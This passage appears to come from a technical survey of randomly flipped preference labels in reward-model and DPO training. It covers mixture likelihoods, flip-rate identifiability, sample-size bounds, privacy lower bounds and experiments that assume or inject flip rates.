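Flipped labels on close pairs resemble ordinary upsets in the same way. The mixture likelihood avoids this bias because it specifies the probability of a flipped label, 1 − p, but close pairs still provide little information about the flip rate. Fujisawa and colleagues also show that ε cancels out of some robust losses. Such a loss can protect the fitted model from bad data without estimating how much there is.

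### The sign and scale of the rewards

The three-response formula determines only the square of 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 0.9 solves it as well as 0.1. This ambiguity affects any dataset, which is why developers conventionally take ε below ½. Reversing every reward turns p into 1 − p, and replacing ε by 1 − ε then restores the original q:

(1 − ε) + [1 − 2(1 − ε)](1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 10% flips therefore predict the same records as rewards of −2, −1 and 0 with 90% flips. The labels cannot show whether they are a mostly accurate record of one set of preferences or a mostly reversed record of the opposite set. The convention that ε is below one half is an assumption about how people and software produce labels. Okabe and colleagues enforce it during training by writing ε as half of a logistic function. Even with a separate flip rate for each annotator, reversing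 the sign of every reward and replacing every rate ε with 1 − ε leaves the predictions unchanged.

A more practical difficulty is that the flip rate is hard to distinguish from the scale of the rewards. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the flip rate is 0.1. The better response then wins 59.8% of recorded comparisons between neighbours and 68.5% of those between A and C. A model with no flips and all rewards multiplied by 0.78 predicts 59.6% and 68.5%. An optimizer can therefore increase the flip rate and the reward margins together with almost no change in the loss.

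Okabe and colleagues deal with this trade-off when they estimate ε with a fixed reward function. They use a separate scale factor to convert reward differences into log-odds, and they average over its plausible values instead of fixing it. They also need a prior on the scale, because it can grow without bound when the rewards rank nearly every pair the same way the labels do. At an infinite scale, the model gives the lower-reward response no chance of being preferred, so every label that favors it counts as a flip.

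The trade-off does limited harm to the ranking of responses. The flip rate ε is hardest to estimate when all margins are small, but it also matters least to the ranking then, because ignoring flips shrinks the margins almost evenly and tends to preserve their order. The scale of the margins still matters to developers who use the predicted probabilities directly or weigh the reward against a penalty.

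### A different curve gives a different flip rate

Log-odds add because the curve is logistic. Other link functions, the curves that turn margins into choice probabilities, have their own additive scales. The probit link, for example, uses the cumulative normal distribution.

The records from rewards of 2, 1 and 0 were 68.5%, 68.5% and 80.5%. With the logistic curve, they imply a flip rate of 0.10. With the probit curve, the margins add up at a flip rate of 0.13, and the three frequencies are fitted just as exactly. For rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the probit curve raises the estimate only from 0.100 to 0.102, because A beats C almost every time under either curve.

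Developers who don't assume a particular link function can rule out a flip rate of zero only if the dataset includes pairs that are nearly certain under every plausible link function. Suppose all the margins in a dataset lie between −3 and 3. A curve that equals ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) in that range, rises to 1 above it and falls to 0 below it is a valid link function, and it explains all the labels without flips.

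The share of contrary labels on the clearest pairs in a preference dataset overstates the flip rate if those pairs are not clear enough. Perceptual experiments have the same problem, since errors on the easiest stimuli may come from low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli as well as from lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist where the fitted curve has levelled off.

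### Misrecorded outcomes in econometrics

Economists met the same problem in survey data, where an interviewer may tick the wrong box for a yes-or-no question. The standard treatment is by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. Let α₀ be the probability that a true "no" appears as a "yes", and α₁ the probability that a true "yes" appears as a "no". If F is the probability of a true "yes" given a person's characteristics, the probability of a recorded "yes" is

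α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)F

Setting both error rates to ε gives the mixture likelihood. Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that maximum likelihood with the two error rates, α₀ and α₁, as extra parameters is consistent (the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows) if α₀ + α₁ < 1. For equal rates, this condition becomes ε < ½. The method needs no second, more reliable measurement of the outcome. In simulations, ignoring a misclassification rate of just 2% caused significant bias.

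Hausman's example uses a large US survey that recorded whether people had changed jobs. A probit model with misclassification estimated α₀ at 6% and α₁ at 31%, so almost a third of actual job changes would have gone unrecorded. The economists then dropped the probit curve. They estimated the effects of people's characteristics from rankings alone and fitted the response curve by isotonic regression, which assumes only that the curve never falls. This gave 4% for α₀ and 40% for α₁.

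Hausman describes the two sets of results as quite similar, and most of the estimated effects changed little. But the error rate for job changers rose by nine percentage points, so in this example the error rate depended more on the assumed curve than most of the effects did. The ranking-based method also suggests that developers who need only an ordering could sometimes do without estimating ε, though it applies to an index with a modest number of coefficients, not a neural network.

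Constant error rates are a strong assumption in surveys too. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, find that corrections based on this assumption are sensitive to the functional form and can make the bias worse when misclassification depends on people's characteristics. Assuming a single ε could also make the bias worse if, say, annotators make more mistakes on long answers. Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proves that a model can remain identifiable even when the error rates vary with the covariates in unknown ways. But identifiability only describes what unlimited data could determine, and the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 shows how much data may be needed in practice.

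### Conditions for a consistent joint fit

For a reward model, joint maximum likelihood means choosing r and ε together to minimize the average of −log q. The estimator is consistent under four conditions.

The labels must be independent draws from the mixture, with the logistic curve and a single flip rate below one half. The candidate reward functions must include the true one, and their parameters must stay bounded and fixed in number as labels accumulate. The optimizer must find the global minimum, which is not guaranteed when the loss is non-convex. No other combination of rewards and flip rate may produce the same recorded label frequencies on the pairs that annotators keep comparing.

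Three responses are enough to meet the last condition for ε if no two are tied and every pair is compared. Once the formula gives the flip rate, we can compute each compared pair's margin from its frequency. If a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, the margins determine all the rewards up to an added constant.

By a standard argument, with very many labels the average loss is lowest only when q equals the true recorded frequency on every pair, and by the last condition only the true rewards and flip rate produce those frequencies. For a large reward model trained on a typical dataset, the condition on parameters is the hardest to meet, because the network may have more parameters than there are labels.

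### Lapse rates in perception research

Psychologists have more experience estimating an error rate alongside a curve. Their psychometric function describes how the share of correct answers rises with the strength of a stimulus. Its threshold is the strength at which performance reaches a set level, and its slope measures how quickly performance improves. Lapses keep the ceiling of the curve below 100%. In a task with two options, this gap, which psychologists call the lapse rate, equals the flip rate. *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* fits left–right choices with exactly the mixture formula, using a cumulative normal curve.

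Researchers often fixed the lapse rate at zero. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show that a single error can then badly distort the fitted slope. Their example has six stimulus levels with about 50 trials at each. At the highest level, the participant gets every trial right until the last, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, this one trial cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. With a free lapse rate, the slope is 1.062 and the estimated lapse rate is 0.014.

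They placed that lapse at an unusually strong stimulus, so they also simulated more ordinary experiments, with lapse rates of up to 5%. Fixing the rate at zero lowered the estimated slope by as much as 30%. Fixing it at another value helped only if that value was within about 0.01 of the true rate. Collecting more trials left the bias unchanged but narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong answer.

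An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit likewise fixes the flip rate at zero. The simulations suggest that fixing it at a guessed value instead will not reliably remove the bias. But a reward model has many more parameters than a psychometric function, and the safe margin of 0.01 may not apply to it.

Wichmann and Hill recommended leaving the lapse rate free between 0 and 0.06. They reported that, with at least 480 trials, this gave essentially unbiased thresholds and slopes but estimated the lapse rate poorly. Lapses are rare, and only those on easy trials visibly affect the fit. Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed the bias from assuming no lapses, but still found significant and systematic bias in thresholds and slopes when the lapse rate was free.

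*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a tutorial for the curve-fitting package Palamedes Toolbox, shows how fitting a free rate can fail. It simulates 3,000 trials from an observer who never lapses, divided equally among five stimulus levels. The observer answers only 85% of trials correctly even at the strongest level. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 0.066 and 0.1 fit about equally well and are almost identical over the tested range, although their thresholds and slopes differ. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates is only slightly narrower than the prior. Reward models have the same trade-off between flips and the scale of the rewards.

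The tutorial recommends adding "free trials", with a stimulus so strong that any error is almost certainly a lapse. It also suggests sharing one lapse rate across several experimental conditions, so that more trials contribute to the estimate. A single ε for a whole preference dataset already pools the labels this way. The equivalent of free trials would be pairs with an obvious answer, such as a competent reply against gibberish. They would measure the flip rate of the whole dataset only if annotators were as attentive to them as to other pairs.

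### A network that memorizes its labels

All of this assumes that the reward function cannot fit each label separately. A large network often can, and joint maximum likelihood then drives the estimated flip rate towards zero no matter how many labels are flipped.

With a flip rate of 0.1, even a model that predicts every true preference perfectly has an average loss of 0.325 on pairs where annotators never disagree. A network can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by giving every recorded choice a large enough positive margin, provided that ε also goes to zero. The likelihood on the training labels is therefore higher for a network that memorizes them than for one that has learned the true preferences and flip rate.

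In EM, this happens over successive steps, each of which sets ε to the average flip posterior τ over the dataset. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a flipped label has a margin of −4. Its τ is 0.86, so it raises the estimated flip rate. Once the network has memorized the label and its margin is 4, τ is only 0.002. If every label reaches that margin, the next estimate of ε is 0.002, and the one after that is about 0.00004.

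As the flip rate falls, the network also loses its protection against flipped labels it has not yet memorized. For a label with a margin of −4, the gradient is 0.12 when ε is 0.1 and 0.88 when ε is 0.002. The network then learns the remaining flipped labels almost as fast as it would under the log loss.

A reward model cannot memorize contradictory labels, such as two opposite labels on the same pair or three labels that place A above B, B above C and C above A, because no set of scores satisfies them all. These contradictions never arise if each response appears in only one comparison. Labeling each of those pairs repeatedly would keep the margins finite but would not identify ε, since a free margin for each pair can match the pair's recorded label frequency without any flips.

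Okabe and colleagues measured the effect on part of their expert labels. They estimated a flip rate of 0.068 on the comparisons used to train the reward and 0.304 on held-out comparisons. Both estimates rely on an approximate margin that overstated the flip rate by about 0.2 in tests with known flips, so 0.304 is not a believable rate for the experts. The gap still shows how far memorization can lower the estimate, so they discard the flip rate learned during training and estimate ε only on held-out comparisons.

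## How many more comparisons random flips require

Developers who know the flip rate ε can correct for it, but noisy labels still carry less information than clean ones. To learn the rewards equally well, developers need at least 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The minimum is 1.23 times as many at a flip rate of 0.05 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

This factor appears in an error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for DPO with the unbiased corrected loss, which is the log loss minus a linear term in the margin. The bound shows how the error scales, but it understates how many more comparisons flips require on clear pairs.

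### An error bound for a known flip rate

The theorem is simplest for a log-linear policy, which amounts to a language model with only its last layer trainable. Each response has a fixed feature vector φ, and its log-probability is θ·φ plus a normalizing constant, where θ is the vector of trainable weights. The DPO margin is then β(θ − θ₀)·x, where x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and θ₀ is the reference model's weight vector.

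Let θ* be the weights of the optimal policy and θ̂ the weights that minimize the corrected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √[(d + log(1/δ))/n] + C′B√λ

- n is the number of labels and d the number of weights.
- β is the constant in DPO's implicit reward.
- γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take within the assumed limits on the weights and features. It is about 0.018 if margins can reach 4.
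- B is the greatest allowed length of θ.
- λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable when the compared pairs do not vary in every direction of feature space. If they do, it can be zero.
- C and C′ are fixed constants, whose values the theorem leaves unspecified.

When λ is zero, β‖θ̂ − θ*‖ is the root-mean-square error of the fitted margins on the pairs that annotators compared. The theorem therefore limits this error to the order of √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)). Without a value for C, developers cannot use the theorem to calculate how many labels to buy, only how that number changes with d, γ and ε.

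### Where the flips enter the proof

Multiplying the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε simplifies the algebra without moving the minimum. The loss on one label becomes (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) − εz, where ℓ is the log loss and z is the margin. Its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − q), so gradient descent pushes each label's margin up with weight 1 − q, the probability of observing the opposite label.

At the true weights, these pushes cancel on average. For example, a pair with a margin of 4 and a flip rate of 0.05 has a q of 0.934. The better response is labelled as preferred in 93.4% of records, and each of these pushes the margin up with weight 0.066. The other 6.6% push it down with weight 0.934. Frequency times weight is 0.062 in both cases.

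In a finite dataset, the pushes don't cancel exactly. Each push lies between −1 and 1 whatever the flip rate, so the average of n pushes is typically off by roughly 1/√n. Chowdhury and colleagues use a concentration inequality to show that the leftover gradient across d weights is of order √(d/n).

The curvature of the loss determines how far this leftover gradient moves the minimum. The second derivative with respect to the margin is (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), which is the same for both labels and at least (1 − 2ε)γ. Dividing the leftover gradient by the curvature gives √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)). The gradient with respect to θ contains one factor of β and the curvature contains two, so dividing leaves one β in the denominator.

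The factor 1 − 2ε therefore comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. Flips flatten the loss, so a given chance imbalance in the labels shifts the fitted weights further.

### From parameter error to lost reward

An error in the weights matters to developers only if it lowers the trained policy's reward. Policies with similar weights give similar responses, so they earn similar average rewards. But the theorem bounds the error only along the feature directions that the comparisons covered. If the compared responses never differed in length, for example, the labels would contain no information about the value of length, and a policy that varied the length of its responses could do badly.

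Chowdhury and colleagues express this coverage condition as a ratio κ. It compares how much features vary among the responses of any policy in the class with how much they vary among the responses of the model that generated the comparisons. They assume that the generating model's responses vary in every direction, which keeps κ finite. The loss of reward relative to the optimal policy is then at most

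r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖

where r_max is the largest possible reward. If the sample of compared pairs also covers every direction, keeping the loss below Δ takes a number of labels of order

κd / (Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²)

with r_max treated as a constant. The flip rate appears only in the last term of the denominator. The table gives the resulting sample factor.

| Flip rate ε | 1 − 2ε | Sample factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Clean labels worth 10,000 flipped ones, at most |
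|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.23 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 400 |

Random flips can greatly increase the number of comparisons required without causing a large loss of reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the best reward gain from optimizing against a fitted reward model grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, a flip rate of 0.2, which makes 300,000 comparisons equivalent to 108,000, would lower the gain by 4%, and a flip rate of 0.4 would lower it by 14%. These figures are extrapolations, because the noisy labels in the paper's experiments contained Bradley–Terry upsets but no flips.

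When the sample may not cover every direction, the 2024 proof needs a larger λ, which adds a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving that term takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a √(1/n) term. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyses the same loss with a smaller λ and recovers the √(1/n) rate, so the slow term came from the earlier proof, not the flips.

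The same reasoning applies to reward models because, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, the corrected loss stays unbiased when a separate reward model supplies the margin. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) had already bounded the parameter error at order √(d/n)/(γ(1 − 2ε)) in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. They also proved a bound with the same 1 − 2ε factor for stochastic gradient descent that uses each label once, which is closer to how developers train large models.

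With a separate reward model, the comparisons can cover fewer policies. Zhou and colleagues show that developers can choose a policy pessimistically, judging each candidate by the lowest reward that the error bound allows. The comparisons then need to cover only the policy the developers hope to match. The DPO bound requires coverage of every policy in the class, because DPO does not track uncertainty.

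The theorem is much weaker for neural policies because its bound contains an extra term that depends on how strongly the network's outputs curve as its weights change. This term is zero for a log-linear policy, but for a neural policy it does not shrink with more labels, and it grows as ε approaches one half. Applying the sample factor to a network that trains all its layers is therefore an extrapolation from the linear case.

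### How much information one label keeps

The theorem applies one factor to the whole dataset, but flips remove far more information from some comparisons than from others. The loss for each pair can be calculated using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of a label depends on the margin, relative to the randomness of the label. With many labels on one pair, the variance of the estimated margin is one divided by the total information from those labels.

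The mixture probability q changes with the margin at the rate (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p), and a label with probability q has variance q(1 − q). The information in one label is the square of the first divided by the second:

(1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)² / [q(1 − q)]

Without flips, q equals p and the information reduces to p(1 − p). The table shows what share of this information remains with flips. Its last two columns give the approximate number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of the margin to 0.5.

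| Margin | Share kept, ε = 0.05 | Share kept, ε = 0.2 | Labels needed without flips | Labels needed, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 36% | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 64% | 19% | 38 | 59 |
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 230 | 980 |
| 6 | 4% | 0.6% | 1,600 | 40,000 |

When a margin is large, its size can be estimated only from how rarely annotators choose the worse response. At a margin of 4, they choose it 1.8% of the time, but a flip rate of 0.05 raises the recorded rate to 6.6%. Most of the records favoring the worse response are then flips, which contain no information about whether the margin is 4 or 5. On a tied pair, flips leave the recorded frequency at one half and only make it less sensitive to the margin.

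Flips destroy the evidence in clear pairs about how much better one response is than the other. A few labels still suffice to show which response is better, and clear pairs remain the best source of information about ε.

### Why the theorem's factor is a minimum

After random flips, a pair keeps a fraction (1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)] of its information. Flips move every probability towards one half, so q(1 − q) is at least p(1 − p) and the ratio is at most 1. A pair therefore keeps at most (1 − 2ε)² of its information, and only a tied pair keeps that much. The same limit holds when many pairs share a model's weights, because the information in a dataset is a sum over its pairs.

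The theorem gives a factor of 1.23, even though a pair with a margin of 4 needs 4.3 times as many labels, because 1.23 is the ratio between upper bounds on the error at two flip rates. The bound for clean labels is already very loose on clear pairs, since the proof allows the gradient from each label to be as noisy as on a tied pair.

For a single pair with a margin of 4, the variance of the estimated margin is about 57/n without flips and 245/n with a flip rate of 0.05. The theorem's argument, using the largest possible gradient variance of ¼ and the curvature at this margin, gives upper bounds of 801/n and 989/n. Both bounds are correct, but flips increase the bound by a factor of only 1.23, while the true variance increases by a factor of 4.3.

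Developers who use the table of sample factors to plan a dataset should therefore treat its entries as minimums. The entries are reasonable estimates if most pairs are close. If the dataset includes many lopsided pairs and the developers want accurate margins on them, they may need several times as many comparisons as the table indicates.

### The mixture likelihood makes better use of clear pairs

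On a single pair, the mixture loss and the corrected loss give the same estimate. They differ when pairs share weights, because only the mixture loss reduces the influence of labels that the other comparisons contradict.

Suppose the reward is a single weight w times one feature, with a true w of 1. The feature differs by 1 in half of the comparisons and by 4 in the other half. With clean labels, the variance of the estimated weight is 4.2/n. At a flip rate of 0.05, it rises to 9.2/n with the mixture loss and 12.9/n with the corrected loss, so the corrected loss needs about 40% more labels than the mixture loss for the same accuracy. With enough labels and the right ε, the mixture loss is always at least as accurate as the corrected loss, because maximum likelihood uses all the information in the labels.

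The proved bounds, however, are better for the corrected loss. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan also bound the error of the mixture likelihood, but that bound is weaker and covers only low flip rates. For ε = 0.05 and margins limited to 1, it contains a factor of 8.8, compared with 1.11 in the bound for the corrected loss. Their proof requires the loss to be convex, which limits how large the margins can be.

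They require the largest allowed margin to be below log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.94 at this flip rate. The argument appears to need half that limit, because the mixture loss stops being convex at a margin of −1.47. With either limit, the bound is weaker because a non-convex loss is hard to analyse, so it is not evidence that the mixture likelihood needs more labels.

### Lower bounds from label privacy

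Research on privacy shows that no loss can eliminate the need for extra comparisons when labels are flipped. This research applies here because one standard way to protect annotators' privacy is to flip their labels on purpose.

In randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, each answer is reversed with a known probability before anyone else sees it. An annotator can then always deny having made the recorded choice. Differential privacy measures the protection by a budget b, which limits how much more likely a record can be under one true answer than under the other. For randomized response that ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, so

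b = log[(1 − ε)/ε]

A flip rate of 0.05 corresponds to a privacy budget of 2.94, and a flip rate of 0.4 to a budget of 0.41. The privatized data have the same distribution as data from the flip model with a known ε, so theorems about either setting apply to the other.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove that no estimator working from labels with this protection can have an average squared error below the order of

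d/n + d/[(e^b − 1)²n]

The proof picks a large set of reward parameters that are well separated but predict similar labels. An accurate estimator could tell them apart, but private labels differ so little from one candidate to the next that n of them do not contain enough information. In terms of the flip rate, 1/(e^b − 1) equals ε/(1 − 2ε), and the lower bound becomes

(d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²]

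At a flip rate of 0.4, the bracket is 5 and the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the upper bound is 25. The two never differ by more than a factor of five at any flip rate. They grow equally fast as ε approaches one half, so the steep rise in the table of sample factors is unavoidable.

The lower bound is too coarse to be useful when flips are rare. At ε = 0.05 the bracket is 1.003, and the bound holds only up to an unspecified constant. The Fisher information is more useful here, since it implies that even the best estimator needs at least 1.23 times as many labels as without flips in large samples.

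The upper and lower bounds on the error differ much more in their dependence on γ, because only the upper bound contains 1/γ. If margins can reach 4, 1/γ is 57, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,200 in the number of labels. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan leave a milder dependence as an open problem, and Zhou and colleagues note that nearly all existing results on learning from preferences also depend on 1/γ. The theory therefore determines how the number of labels needed changes with the flip rate far more precisely than it determines the number itself.

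The same dependence on the flip rate appears when a policy is judged by its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025). With randomized response, the shortfall is of order 1/[(e^b − 1)²n], with a matching lower bound. This shortfall shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the number of labels needed for a given shortfall still grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)² when ε approaches one half.

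Random flips require more comparisons because flipping every label independently multiplies the main error term. Privacy can be protected without multiplying that term. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan show that if a trusted party holds the true labels and adds noise once, while fitting the reward model, the extra error shrinks as 1/n, so in a large dataset it is negligible beside the ordinary error of order 1/√n. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also apply privacy to reward learning as a whole and find that it adds a separate term to the usual error.

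The 2023 simulations used privacy budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to flip rates of about 0.48, 0.38 and 0.27. The smallest budget protects individual labels most strongly, and its sample factor is about 400. With between 1,000 and 10,000 simulated comparisons, the estimator that used flipped labels had larger errors than the one that added noise once.

### A misstated or estimated flip rate

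All these bounds assume that the developers know ε, so none covers the error that a tuned or guessed value introduces.

The closest available result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who let an adversary overwrite up to a fraction α of the labels, on top of the known flips. They then apply the corrected loss. A misstated flip rate fits this setting because, if the developers assume a rate of 0.05 and the true rate is 0.10, the data look as if someone had flipped 5.6% of the labels before the assumed flips.

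When the comparisons cover every feature direction, the error bound has two parts, one of order α/γ and the other of order 1/(γ(1 − 2ε)√n). More labels shrink only the second, so a wrong flip rate leaves an error that no amount of data removes. This is consistent with the wrongly fitted margins in the earlier examples.

This bound covers the worst an adversary could do, and misstating the flip rate usually does less harm. On close pairs, it mostly rescales the margins, by a factor of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 in this example, and keeps the responses in the same order.

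If the adversary corrupts labels after the known flips rather than before them, the α term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), because the corrected loss amplifies every recorded label, including the corrupted ones, to compensate for the flips. Bad labels from a faulty export script therefore do more damage than the same number of bad labels that existed before the flips.

If the developers estimate ε from the same labels as the rewards, none of these theorems applies, but the Fisher information still shows how many more labels they need in large samples. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the flip rate is 0.1, and each of the three pairs has 1,000 labels. The margin between the best and worst responses has a standard error of 0.10 if ε is known and 0.47 if it has to be estimated. Reducing the standard error from 0.47 to 0.10 would take about 22 times as many labels. These figures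 are approximate, because at this sample size the best-fitting flip rate is sometimes zero.

Almost all of this extra uncertainty comes from the trade-off between the flip rate and the scale of the rewards. This trade-off hardly affects estimates of the relative sizes of the margins. The standard error of the difference between the two steps, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, is 0.13 whether or not the developers know ε.

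In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) address flips that an attacker chooses, which are a different problem from random flips. Their method discards or down-weights the pairs whose reversal would move the gradient most. Its guarantees hold for every choice of up to K flipped labels, but if K is a fixed share of the dataset, the error they allow does not shrink as the dataset grows.

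## Experiments that train with an assumed flip rate

The flip rate ε of a real dataset is unknown, so experimenters have either assumed a value or deliberately flipped some labels they trusted.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained its reward models with the exact mixture likelihood. It assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, which is a flip rate of 0.05. The paper included this chance because people still make errors when one clip is far better than the other. Perception research uses lapse rates for the same reason.

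Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. The reward models learned from 700 human labels per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. A flip rate of 0.05 would mean about 35 flipped labels per robotics task and 275 per Atari game.

The paper lists the random-answer assumption among several modifications that had helped in early experiments, and refers to its ablation study for an analysis. That study separately changes how the algorithm picks queries, the number of reward predictors, the timing of the labels, the regularization and the length of the clips. It also replaces comparisons with true scores. No version changes the random-answer rate, so the paper does not measure what the 10% assumption contributed.

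Its experiments with synthetic labels offer an indirect check. A program compared the clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward, so the real flip rate was zero. If these runs kept the usual setting, their ε was 0.05 too high. Even so, robotics agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

One reason may be that the algorithm rescales the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation before training the agent. A wrong flip rate mostly stretches or shrinks the margins, and the rescaling cancels any change that multiplies all margins by the same factor.

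### Movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues compared several losses on a task where they controlled the flip rate. The task was for gpt2-large, already fine-tuned on IMDb movie reviews, to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They generated four reviews per opening, paired them up and kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs after flipping each label with probability 0.4.

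They tested the losses in DPO and with a separate reward model, which they then used to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The table gives the mean true reward of the generated reviews after 1,000 training steps for DPO and after one pass over the data for PPO.

| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, log loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
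| Flipped labels, log loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The rewards for the model trained with plain DPO had a standard deviation of 0.32, about what we would get if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. So that model probably wrote a clearly negative review about one time in eight, while the model trained with the corrected loss almost never did.

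The fitted margins explain the order in the DPO column. The clean labels always favour the review with the higher reward, so 60% of the labels still do after flipping. With many labels, the log loss fits a margin of 0.41 to such data and the conservative loss fits only 0.08, while the corrected loss raises the margin without limit. A larger DPO margin moves the policy further from its reference model, and on this task moving further towards positive reviews is nearly always right. The experiment therefore shows that the corrected loss undoes the shrinkage of the margin, but it provides less evidence about whether the loss ranks responses better.

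By the same explanation, the conservative loss should be below the log loss in the PPO column, but it was above. This may be due to chance, since the standard deviations measure variation among reviews, not among repeated training runs. Plain DPO's mean reward fell from 0.93 at 200 steps to 0.72 at 400, then rose to 0.88 at 600. With the corrected loss, it was 0.99 at every checkpoint, so that loss's advantage is more convincing.

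The task is too easy to show how much information the flips destroyed. At a flip rate of 0.4, 10,000 labels carry at most as much information as 400 clean ones, yet training with the corrected loss did as well as training on clean data. Presumably a few hundred clean comparisons would have been enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not test the exact mixture likelihood.

### Dialogue data with an unknown flip rate

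Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without adding flips. Since they did not know the true rate, they trained gpt2-large with the corrected loss at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and compared accuracy on part of the test set, where 0.1 did best. They then used 0.1 for the conservative loss too, and repeated the comparison with the larger Llama-2-7b.

A language model judged whether each trained model's answer was better than the response annotators had chosen. The table shows the percentage improvement in this win rate over that of the model before preference training.

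| Loss | gpt2-large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Unbiased corrected, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The losses rank in the same order as in the DPO results on IMDb, but the evidence is weaker. The corrected loss beats plain DPO by only 2.1 points on the smaller model, and it was the only loss whose ε the researchers tuned. The best value, 0.1, was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

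### How to choose ε, and what a wrong value does

An advantage of choosing ε by accuracy is that random flips in the validation labels do not change which model has the highest expected accuracy, although they make the differences harder to see. With a flip rate of 0.2, true accuracies of 70% and 72% appear as 62% and 63.2%. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and a wrong flip rate mainly changes its size.

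Log loss depends on the size of the margin, but on validation labels that include flips it favours a model whose margins are too small. For a pair with a true margin of 4 and a flip rate of 0.05, a model with the correct margin has an average log loss of 0.283 on these labels, while a model with a margin of 2.65 has 0.244. Developers who tuned ε by this loss would tend to pick zero. They could avoid this by collecting clean validation labels or by scoring each candidate with the mixture loss at its own ε.

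Some developers may simply use a conventional flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that rates from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but cites no measurement. The choice of rate within this range noticeably affects the fitted margins. If the true rate is 0.05 and each pair has many labels, the mixture and corrected losses both fit the following margins.

| True margin | Assumed ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
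|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2 | 2.56 | infinite |

Some of the shrinkage remains if the assumed flip rate is too low, while too high a rate stretches the margins of clear pairs more than those of close ones and can again push margins to infinity.

### Simulations that include the exact mixture

Luo and colleagues compared the mixture likelihood with the other losses in simulations. The true reward was linear in 10 or 50 features, and each dataset had 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, with choices drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. The researchers set aside a fifth of the comparisons with clean labels and chose each method's ε by its log loss on them. The table gives the error of the fitted weight vector relative to the length of the true one, averaged over 12 settings with 100 datasets each.

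| Labels flipped | Log loss | Conservative | Unbiased corrected | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

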